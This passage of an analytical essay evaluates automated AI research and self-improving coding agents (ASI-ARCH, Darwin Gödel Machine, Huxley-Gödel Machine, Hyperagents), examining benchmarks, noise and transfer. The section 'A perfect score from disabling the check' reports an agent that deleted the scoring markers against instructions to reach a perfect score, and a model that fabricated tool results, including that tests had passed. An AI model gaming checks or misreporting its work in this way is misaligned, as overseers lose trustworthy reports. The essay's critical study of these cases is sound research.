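The check on future tokens guards against the most obvious form of reward hacking. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a layer that accidentally lets it see that token will score very well but be useless. The system also rejected any design whose training loss (its prediction error) was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, assuming that such a low loss came from reward hacking. This rule is sensible, but it would also reject a real breakthrough of that size.

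### A score that is one-third opinion

The system ranked designs by

fitness = ⅓ · [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's rating]

The function σ turns any improvement into a score between 0 and 1. It is steep near zero, so small gains noticeably change the score, and flat at the ends, so one huge gain can't dominate. The rating comes from another language model, which reads the design and grades its novelty, complexity and correctness, along with how well training converged.

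Liu, Nan and colleagues included the judge to discourage reward hacking, but it creates other problems. The team anchored its ten-point scale by giving DeltaNet a 5 and Gated DeltaNet a 10, which become 0.44 and 1 after rescaling. A design that the judge rates equal to Gated DeltaNet therefore gains about 0.19 in fitness over one it rates equal to DeltaNet, regardless of how well the trained models perform. When the team later trained DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet had the lower average accuracy.

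The judge's rating also mattered more as the search went on. Once good candidates reached the flat part of σ, further benchmark gains hardly changed their fitness, so the rating increasingly decided which of them became parents. The team intended this shift from measured gains to refinement. But late in the search, one language model was largely choosing among another's ideas, and the two may share blind spots.

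### From 1,773 trials to five finalists

The first stage trained 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters on about a billion tokens each, and tested them on up to 500 questions per benchmark. About 150 designs moved on to 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the DeltaNet baselines. The team calls these 105 state of the art. The team then picked five with different approaches to train at 1.3 billion parameters. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

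At 340 million parameters, all 105 successful designs scored at least 1.2 points above DeltaNet on an average of seven tasks, and most led by more than two, so their success wasn't just luck. However, the models trained on only about three tokens per parameter. A layer that helps a model learn quickly at the start can score very well in such a short run and lose much of its advantage with more training.

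Something like that seems to have happened. Three of the finalists appear by name in the team's list of results at 340 million parameters, so we can compare their lead over DeltaNet on the same seven tasks at both sizes:

| Design | Lead at 340 million | Lead at 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 2.86 | 1.44 |
| PathGatedFusionNet | 2.53 | 0.68 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 2.26 | 0.68 |
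| Gated DeltaNet (human design) | 0.94 | −0.88 |

The three AI designs lost between half and three quarters of their lead. Gated DeltaNet lost all of its lead, but only because it did unusually badly on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

The smallest trials were poor at ranking the surviving designs. Among the 105 survivors, the design with the best benchmark score at 20 million parameters finished in the lower half at 340 million, and the leader at 340 million had been in the lower half at 20 million. The small trials were still useful for separating promising designs from bad ones, which the first cut had already removed, but they couldn't identify the best of the promising designs.

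### The main result

The final test used eight accuracy tasks that had guided the search and six that had not. All figures in the table are percentage points of accuracy, and the gains are relative to DeltaNet.

| Design | Eight search tasks | Six new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (accuracy) | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Average gain of the five finalists | +0.77 | +0.29 |
| Gain of the best finalist overall | +1.52 | +0.25 |
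| Gain of Mamba2 (human design) | +0.71 | −0.13 |
| Gain of Gated DeltaNet (human design) | −0.67 | −0.46 |

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports the same results and concludes that the gains aren't due to overfitting because they carry over to new tasks. It notes that the best finalist gained 0.97 points over all 14 tasks, nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34.

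However, about nine tenths of those 0.97 points come from the eight tasks used in the search. On the six new tasks, the finalists kept little more than a third of their average gain, and one of the five did slightly worse than DeltaNet. The new tasks also give coarse scores. Scores on QA4MRE, for example, move in steps of 0.83 points, which is what a test of 120 questions would give. A single question moves the six-task average by 0.14 points, half of the finalists' gain on the new tasks.

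The drop from 0.77 to 0.29 is weaker evidence against the AI designs than it first appears, because Mamba2 shows much the same split even though ASI-ARCH didn't select it. Mamba2 gains 0.71 on the search tasks and loses slightly on the six new tasks. The new tasks may be less sensitive to the choice of architecture, in which case a smaller gain on them isn't a sign of overfitting. I wouldn't put much weight on one comparison, though, and Mamba2's human designers may well have had some of the same popular benchmarks in mind.

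In the team's measurements, the five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, needed 42% to 99% more memory, and processed prompts at little more than half its speed. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so DeltaNet could have trained on nearly 30% more text in the time the average finalist took. The extra text might have closed some of the gap. Better low-level code could speed up the finalists, but ASI-ARCH doesn't write code at that level.

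Xu and colleagues report that the 1.3-billion-parameter models were trained on 100 billion tokens in the final training, while Liu, Nan and colleagues report 15 billion. The smaller figure fits the step count and batch size in the ASI-ARCH account, which multiply to 15.7 billion tokens.

### Reruns and other families of model

For the revised version, the team reran the whole pipeline twice with a different designer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, collecting 120 results each time. The best raw fitness, out of a possible 3, was 2.52 in one run and 2.43 in the other, and the two curves were similar. A further run replaced the human-prepared literature notes with notes compiled by GPT-5.5, and reached 2.55. The AI notes were about as good as the human ones, since switching between them changed the result less than repeating the run did. These runs show that the search can reliably raise its own score, but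 they aren't evidence about transfer, because a third of that score still comes from the judge's rating.

The team also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system for evolving programs, giving each the same designer and 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH produced a usable design in 37% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. ASI-ARCH's best design also scored about one point higher in accuracy. But the best of 45 usable designs should beat the best of ten even if the two systems' usable designs are equally good on average, so ASI-ARCH's main advantage may be that its code works more often.

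To test whether the lessons from DeltaNet would help other architectures, the system summarised what the 105 designs had in common as a set of rules, mostly about routing information along several paths, and applied them to three other efficient architectures. At 340 million parameters, the selected variants improved average accuracy by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA is the closest relative of DeltaNet and had the lowest starting score, and its improved version only matched the unmodified versions of the other two. The rules seem to help a design that lacks the recommended features, and to add little to one that already has good substitutes.

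The team traced about half of all the design ideas to the human literature, 38% to the system's own experiments, and 10% to neither. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from the system's experiments was higher, at 45%, and the share of original ideas was lower, at 7%. The best designs relied on gates and convolutions, which are standard components, and rarely used unusual ones.

### How human proposals fare

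Automated designs should face the same standard as human ones, and most human proposals do badly when someone else tests them.

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and trained them with the same settings, in models of about 220 million parameters. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were small, made the model larger or slower, or were first developed in that same codebase. The last group suggests that some gains depend on undocumented details of the code. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, was among the architectures that generally performed poorly.

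A new design may need its own settings to perform well. The team checked this for one design by trying 25 configurations, and nearly all still did worse than the ordinary Transformer. But Cerruti and colleagues found that the best learning rate differs between attention designs, so shared settings can put some at a disadvantage. In their comparison of models with about 350 million parameters, the newer Gated DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet-2 had higher loss than DeltaNet in every matched setting, while another successor, Kimi Delta Attention, had lower loss. Each result is from a single run.

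*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. They tested 20 designs, including the unmodified baseline, at 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same data with the same recipe and scored it by its average accuracy on 12 tasks.

The team first measured the noise by training the baseline three times with different random seeds. The average scores had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and the team treats gains below about 0.5 points as noise. Testing 19 changes at the usual 5% threshold gives a 62% chance of at least one false success, so the team also applied a strict correction that divides the threshold by 19.

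Six changes beat the baseline before the correction, and two did after it. Those two were Softpick and HybridNorm. Softpick, which sets the smallest attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep a network's internal numbers in range, gained 0.7. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train with any of the three seeds the team tried, and each run broke down at about the same point.

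Loss was a poor guide to accuracy for some attention designs. One change raised the loss by 2.4% and lowered average accuracy by 16 points, while another raised the loss by 3.0% but lowered accuracy by only 6 points. Both changed how the model turns matches between queries and keys into weights. Loss averages over every token in a text, so a model can do well on it and still be bad at finding the one earlier word that answers a question. ASI-ARCH was right to score designs on benchmarks as well as loss.

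The noise estimate offers a rough way to judge ASI-ARCH's finalists, although the data and tasks were different. If the noise in each task is independent, the standard deviation of 0.21 points for an average over 12 tasks becomes about 0.29 for six, and comparing five finalists with a single DeltaNet run raises it to 0.32. The finalists' lead of 0.29 on the six new tasks is therefore less than one standard deviation and could easily be chance. Their lead of 0.77 on the eight search tasks is nearly three standard deviations. The models were trained afresh at 1.3 billion parameters, so luck in the earlier training runs can't explain that lead, but the search may have fitted the designs to those tasks.

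### Small trials as stand-ins for large models

Training 1,773 large models would be too expensive, so ASI-ARCH relied on small ones. Zhao and colleagues' results partly justify this, since all seven of the promising designs that finished training at 3 billion parameters still beat the baseline. But their order changed substantially. Softpick fell from first to sixth among the designs that finished, and a combination that had ranked seventh came first. With only seven designs and one run each, the new order may be mostly noise.

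Small trials might also reject designs that would have been excellent at scale, which would be a more serious problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for such designs in the recent history of language models. It measures how much compute each invention saves in Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, about the size of ASI-ARCH's first trials. Most of the inventions since 2017 each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the saving was about the same at every size.

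The switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the most important invention of the period, was different because its benefit grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, the Transformer's advantage is about 77 times. A search at the smallest size would still have selected the Transformer, but it would have underestimated its advantage at larger sizes.

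A design could also be less efficient than the old one at small scale but more efficient at large scale. Suppose a new layer needs twice as much compute as the old one at a small budget, and its relative efficiency grows with compute to the power 0.15. With a million times more compute, its relative efficiency grows by a factor of 10^0.9, or about 8, so it needs only a quarter as much compute as the old one. ASI-ARCH would have rejected this layer in the first stage. Nobody knows how many such designs exist, since almost every search and every research group starts with small models.

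Gundlach and colleagues also found that the savings from individual changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. The product of the savings measured for each change from the LSTM to a modern Transformer was a factor of 21.7, but together the changes saved a factor of 7.9. A loop that tests each improvement separately and multiplies the results will overstate the total improvement.

*ArchSpace* tries to make small trials more trustworthy by using several sizes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, propose that researchers test every new design at five compute budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest, and fit a curve:

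loss = L∞ + a · C^(−g)

C is the amount of compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and g sets how quickly the rest shrinks. If a new design has a higher loss at small budgets but a steeper curve, the fit can show where it would overtake the old one. Designs that do well then get a much longer test at a billion parameters. Contributors publish their code and results, including failed trials, so that others can see how many attempts came before a success, since the winner's curse depends on that number.

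In the first tests, fuller versions of these curves predicted the loss of four larger models to within 0.5%, at up to ten times the largest budget used for fitting. Errors that small could still put two designs in the wrong order, because their losses can be close. In ASI-ARCH's runs at 340 million parameters, the loss of Gated DeltaNet was only 0.8% below DeltaNet's. The predictions for one baseline were also about 1% too high on average when a billion-parameter model was trained for much longer than the models used for fitting. Even a perfect prediction of loss would not have identified the attention designs that lost 6 and 16 points of accuracy.

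### Context-First DeltaNet

A search from October 2026 avoided several of ASI-ARCH's weaknesses. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) set up 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra as a research team. Each copy had a profile from a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The copies shared results but also kept private notes. A selection rule gave more turns to copies that had recently improved on the team's best design, while still giving the others a chance.

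The scoring had no place for an opinion. It averaged the gains in three measurements, each divided by a fixed scale:

utility = ⅓ · (gain in loss / s₁ + gain in common-sense accuracy / s₂ + gain in retrieval / s₃)

In the retrieval tests, a model has to find a fact hidden in a long text. All models trained with the same amount of compute rather than the same amount of data, so a model whose layer needed more compute per token trained on fewer tokens. The system rejected any layer that made training more than 20% slower than it was with the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2.

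The team trained 63 candidates at 150 million parameters. The best, Context-First DeltaNet, supplements the matrix memory with a single vector that gives every query the same general information about the context. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which improved the loss but weakened retrieval and common-sense reasoning. In response, another of the AI researchers reversed the order, so that the vector stores what it can and the matrix stores the rest.

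Here are its gains over Gated DeltaNet-2, in percentage points:

| Task | Search test, 150 million | Full test, 150 million | Full test, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | +0.2 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Finding a hidden fact | +21.1 | +4.0 | +0.4 |
| Retrieval from real documents | not used | not used | +0.9 |

Retrieval improved by 21 points in the search but by only 4 in the full test of the same models. Random error can't explain most of the gap, because the search used 768 examples, which gives a margin of error of about two points. The more likely cause is that the two tests measure different things. To save time, the search checked whether the model would predict the right continuation given the correct text so far, while the full test made the model write out the answer.

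At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design had the best average of the four models compared in every category, including real documents, which were not used in the search. That is better evidence of transfer than ASI-ARCH produced. Some of the gains are inflated because Gated DeltaNet-2 was a weak baseline on certain tasks. Against the best of the three older designs, the lead shrinks to 0.6 points on common-sense reasoning and 0.2 on real documents, which is within the kind of noise Zhao and colleagues measured.

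The team also ran a second search that scored designs only on predicting text. Its winner was much better than Context-First DeltaNet on one of the two text collections, but worse on the other, and worse at retrieval and reasoning. On common-sense reasoning, it was also worse than the baseline. There was only one search of each kind, but the result supports the LessWrong commenter's preference for a broad suite, as the experiment with a hundred teachers did for AutoML-Zero.

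### Data and training methods

ASI-Evolve applies ASI-ARCH's loop to two more parts of AI development, one of which is cleaning training data. The designer writes instructions for cleaning a category of web text, such as medicine or mathematics, and a language model compares 50 documents before and after cleaning. Xu and colleagues then trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of raw or cleaned text. Cleaning raised the average score on 18 benchmarks from 40.2% to 44.1%.

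This is a larger gain than any of the new attention layers brought, and the search hadn't used the benchmarks to score the cleaning rules. But four multiple-choice tests account for nearly 90% of it, with gains of 12 to 19 points each, while scores on six of the other benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points. The model trained on raw text had scored only a little better than random guessing on those four tests. Small models often learn suddenly how to answer multiple-choice questions. In ArchSpace, for example, a billion-parameter model's score on CSQA, one of the four, rose from 21% to 48% during a short final stage of training. Some of the gain from cleaner data may therefore come from learning the format sooner rather than from knowing more medicine.

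The other application is reinforcement learning for language models, using mathematics problems for training. The standard method, GRPO, compares each of the model's answers with the average of a group. Over 300 rounds, ASI-Evolve found ten alternatives that outperformed GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and three that Xu and colleagues report as significantly better in every domain tested on a 14-billion-parameter model. One of these methods compares answers in pairs and limits how much any one comparison can change the model.

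The best alternative raised the score on AMC32, a set of competition problems, from 67.5% to 80%. Scores on that set move in steps of 2.5 points, so the gain is about five more problems solved out of 40. The alternative also beat GRPO on the other four mathematics tests, by 3.6 to 11.7 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But mathematics tests had also guided the search, and the training run was short, at 250 steps. As Lion showed, a method can do well in short runs and lose its lead later.

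### Whether a better layer makes a better designer

The models that ASI-ARCH produced have at most 1.3 billion parameters and can't do research, so none of them could replace o3 and GPT-4.1 as designers. A swap test would require training one full-size language model with one of the new layers and another with DeltaNet, then giving both the same design task. That would cost far more than the search did. The third condition, that higher-scoring systems are better designers, therefore remains untested for ASI-ARCH, as it was for NASNet.

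Liu, An and colleagues compared designers by rerunning their search with parts of the organisation removed and the same limit of 80 rounds. The full team's best design had a utility of 1.04. The best was 0.54 without the profiles from different fields, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 with equal turns for everyone. These are single runs judged by the development score, so the exact differences mean little, but they suggest that the harness around a model can considerably affect how well it designs. People had designed all four versions, and the loop was not used to improve its own organisation.

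Xu and colleagues tried two language models as the designer on a geometry puzzle, in which the goal is to fit 26 circles in a square with the largest possible total radius. GPT-5-mini and the open model Qwen3-32B reached similar scores. The puzzle is a poor test of which designer is better, because several quite different systems have reached almost exactly the same total and there may be little left to gain.

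As for the fourth condition, the first version of the ASI-ARCH study claims a "scaling law" for discovery, based on a chart in which the number of successful designs rises in a straight line with computing time, at about one success per 190 GPU-hours. The chart counts designs that beat a fixed baseline and doesn't show whether the best one keeps improving. We'd expect a straight line from a designer that stays equally good throughout. If each discovery had made the next one easier, the line would have curved upwards.

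## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a population of agents that rewrite their own code

None of the candidates in the earlier searches could have replaced its designer. But a coding agent can work on its own code, because it fixes software and is itself software.

Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness. The harness turns some of the model's text into actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and returns the results to the model. The search changes only the harness, so it needs no training runs.

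Several groups had already tried parts of this. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a fixed designer writes new agents, tests them and uses the results to write better ones. STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer) also updates the designer, based on the quality of the resulting solutions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent as a single program that solves tasks and changes its own code while running. SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent) edits its whole codebase, and its best-scoring version makes the next edit.

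Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) added a population of agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system keeps every working agent it has produced, and any of them can become a parent. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses test results instead of proofs. Jeff Clune, who had earlier proposed AI-generating algorithms, was one of the senior researchers.

### One round of the loop

The archive starts with a single, deliberately crude agent. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools. One runs commands, and the other can view a file or overwrite it, but only as a whole. Each round goes like this:

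1. The search draws a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed. It picks one general improvement and writes it up like a feature request from a user.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising children get another 140.
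5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The agent therefore relies on o1 to diagnose its failures. The team chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, but saw no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose its own failures.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

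where the score runs from 0 to 1 and "children" counts only those that still work. With no children, an agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, and one that scores 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the search is about ten times as likely to pick the better one. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight is down to 0.045 and the two are about even. Unlike the LessWrong plan, this rule needs no measure of distinctness, because it keeps everything and moves on from parents that have already had many tries.

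The agents can rewrite their prompts, tools and ways of working, but not the model's weights, the benchmark, o1's instructions or the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that the selection rule is also code, which an agent could in principle edit, but they didn't have enough computing power to try it.

### What 80 rounds produced

The team ran the loop on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each from a real problem report in one of 12 Python projects, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes. The agent sees the report and the code, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages, and most of the exercises need changes to only one file.

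In 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Most of the edits were sensible engineering. One lineage gained the ability to replace specific text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and many later agents built on that. Other edits let agents view selected lines, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. The better agents tended to cost more to run, so part of the gain probably comes from spending more on each task.

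The search used only 50 Polyglot tasks for its main score, and on those the best agent improved from 14% to 38%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore held up, though it shrank by nearly a third, as we would expect from the winner's curse.

There is no such check for the 50.0% on SWE-bench, because the tasks behind that score also guided the search. Using 200 tasks keeps the margin of error fairly small, but they came from only three of the 12 projects, and 153 were from the web framework Django. The sample therefore covers few software projects despite its many tasks, like a suite of many levels from a few games.

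### Taking away self-modification or the archive

Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

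The third row gives the most direct evidence on whether better agents are better designers. This version keeps the archive, but the crude starting agent makes all the edits to the other agents' code. It still achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. So a fixed designer, o1's suggestions and a good selection of parent agents were enough to produce most of the improvement without self-improvement.

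The other 40% is evidence for the third condition. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point advantage is probably not luck if the reduced version is about as stable. On SWE-bench, the improved agents also broke their own code less often. In the full system, 51% of children (about 41 agents) could still edit code, compared with 33% (about 26) when the starting agent made the edits. Some of the advantage may come from having more candidates to choose from, as in ASI-ARCH's comparison with OpenEvolve, but producing working code is also part of being a good designer.

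Always picking the best agent as the parent reduced performance about as much as removing self-modification did. This greedy search would have abandoned two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, because they scored worse than their parents. Without an archive, the search made almost no progress, because one bad edit harms every agent that follows.

### Other models, benchmarks and languages

To test whether the harness did more than make up for the quirks of one model, the team ran the best SWE-bench agent with other models. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0%, compared with 23.0% for the starting harness. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0%, a larger difference than with the original model.

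The Polyglot search tested its agents with o3-mini, and the harness it produced hardly helped other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.3% in that harness, up from 32.0% in the starting one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.8%, up from 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains of just over one point are weak support. The score also depends heavily on the underlying model, which the search leaves frozen. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the crude starting harness raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of evolution achieved with o3-mini.

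Transfer between the two benchmarks was also lopsided. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent, and with 200 tasks some of that gain could be chance. Agents may improve more from practice on large codebases than from practice on small exercises. In another experiment, an agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

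These are fair tests of the second condition, since neither search used the other benchmark. But they are all programming tasks, so they can't show whether the agents would be any better at other kinds of work.

### A perfect score from disabling the check

In a side experiment, the team used the loop to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool request and made up the result instead of using the tool. In one log, the agent reported that six tests had passed, though it had never run them.

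The new score measured how well an agent avoided this. The harness added special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. The scoring program looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would mean the model was imitating a tool. The highest possible score was 2.

One agent reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting claims about tools it hadn't used. Another reached 2 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scoring program found nothing wrong even though the invented results were still there.

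This was reward hacking, and selecting the top scorer would have favored the cheating agent over the honest one. People caught it by reading the code. The team had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that reward hacking was more common when agents could see it. Hiding the code didn't prevent the cheating because the score was based on evidence from the harness, which the agents could edit. The same trick wouldn't work on the coding benchmarks, where the tests that determine the score are outside the agent's code.

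The Darwin Gödel Machine did not fully separate the designer from the test. When o1 diagnosed a failure on SWE-bench, it could see the hidden tests for that task, so it could have told the parent agent to build in the answer. The team instructed o1 to suggest only general improvements, and found no sign of memorised answers when it checked the logs and edits.

### Whether good coders have good descendants

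The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. A reasonable argument for this is that each improvement is a change to a codebase, which is what SWE-bench tests. But fixing a bug that someone else has described is different from deciding what a program lacks, and in this system o1 makes that decision. An agent's score may therefore be a good measure of whether it can carry out an edit but a much weaker measure of whether its descendants will improve.

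Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption and built a search that doesn't rely on it. The group includes Schmidhuber. Its search judges an agent by its clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants, and estimates the agent's promise as

promise = tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tasks and its three children passed 15 each, so its clade passed 75 of 240, or 31%. Agent B passed 24 of 60 and its three children passed 27 each, so its clade passed 105 of 240, or 44%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as the next parent, while the Huxley version would favour B.

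The choice is partly random, so a lineage with few results still gets tried. The search also separates making agents from testing them. It tests one agent on one task at a time and can stop spending money on a child that keeps failing, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new child on a whole batch of tasks.

Wang and colleagues also prove that we could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if we knew how good the best member of each agent's clade would eventually be. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and every edit uses one unit of it. A real search has only the results so far, so the theorem gives a reason to look at descendants but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is any good.

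To find out how good it is, the team took the finished family tree from each search and compared the prediction for each agent with the best score that any of its descendants achieved. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The figures below give more weight to predictions based on more tests:

| Search | Prediction based on | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
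| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its clade's results | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. An agent's own score accounted for between 8% and 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, while the clade's results accounted for 61% and 39%. To keep the comparison fair, the team left the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant out of the clade's figure. Giving every prediction equal weight changes the clade's correlations to 0.51 and 0.87, so they aren't very precise, but they are still the highest.

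The correlations show that an agent's score is a poor guide to which lineage to continue, but they don't show that good coders make poor designers, because two other things affect them. With 60 tasks, chance alone moves an agent's score by about six points, which weakens any correlation with it. Inheritance strengthens the correlation, because a child starts with its parent's code, so a good agent will tend to have good descendants even if it's no better than average at making improvements. Separating design skill from a good starting point requires a swap test.

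### Descendants as a selection rule

The new rule did somewhat better in a direct comparison. All three searches started with the same agent and had 800 task attempts each. They used GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench and two Qwen models on Polyglot. The Huxley version's final agent scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 30.5% on Polyglot, while the Darwin version's scored 53.3% and 27.1%, a difference of about two tasks on each benchmark. The saving in processor time was much clearer. On SWE-bench, the Huxley version used 517 hours and the Darwin version used 1,231, though some of that difference came from running more work in parallel.

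A longer search used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and raised the score of a GPT-5 mini agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the improved agent on 207 tasks that hadn't been in the search, taken from a related set called SWE-bench Lite. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so about two thirds of the gain carried over.

The team describes this as human-level agent design, because SWE-agent, the leading human-designed harness, scored 39.6% with the same model. When the team replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5, its agent scored 48.8%, while the best leaderboard entry, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 48.3%. Each lead is one task out of 207. The automated search did well to match human designers, but these scores aren't evidence that it has overtaken them.

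### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine is less suited to tasks outside programming. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could become a better poet without becoming better at changing its own code. The instructions to o1 are also specific to coding, and the agents cannot edit them.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole procedure for proposing edits inside the program that the agents can edit. A hyperagent has two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites both parts. The first meta agent is told simply to modify any part of the codebase. It can see the archive and all earlier results, and must decide for itself what to do. The underlying model, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents stay fixed.

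On Polyglot this did about as well as the original system, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The more interesting results come from two other jobs, which the hyperagents worked on together for 100 rounds. The figures are medians of five runs on held-out tasks:

| System | Predicting paper acceptance | Designing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
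| The same, customised by people | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The first task was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The rise from 0 to 71% overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored 0 for not giving its answers in the required format. An agent that answered "accept" for almost every paper scored 49%, so the improvement over guessing is about 20 points, which is still useful.

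For the robot task, the agents wrote reward functions, the formulas used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. A reward for height alone produces a robot that stands very straight, which scores 0.35. The hyperagents usually wrote rewards that made it jump. This is better evidence of transfer than a test on similar tasks would have been, although the robot and simulator were the same.

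Full hyperagents did significantly better than hyperagents with a fixed meta agent on both jobs, but their lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't statistically significant. The main benefit of an editable procedure so far may be that people don't have to rewrite it for each new kind of task.

### Moving the editor to a new job

The team also tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. It took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them a third job, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. For 50 rounds, the meta agent improved the task agent but couldn't change itself. The score is the share of grades that matched a human expert's.

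| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The first and third rows make up a swap test. An early and a late designer started with the same task agent and number of rounds, and the late designer did far better in every run. This is the most direct support for the third condition among the cases so far. The late designers had developed habits that would help with almost any job, such as recording scores across generations and keeping notes on what had gone wrong. In one stored note, a designer wrote that an edit had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and the next edit tightened the criteria.

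The size of the difference is misleading, though. Here too the starting agent scored 0 because it gave answers in the wrong format, and in most runs the early designer never fixed this. The experiment shows that the late designers could find and repair a basic fault that the early one usually didn't fix, but not how two competent designers would compare. The budget also limited the number of rounds rather than model calls, and an evolved agent may make more calls in each round.

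With more time, the advantage mostly disappeared. When whole hyperagents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all the settings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause. The evidence on the fourth condition is therefore negative so far, and they say they haven't demonstrated self-accelerating progress.

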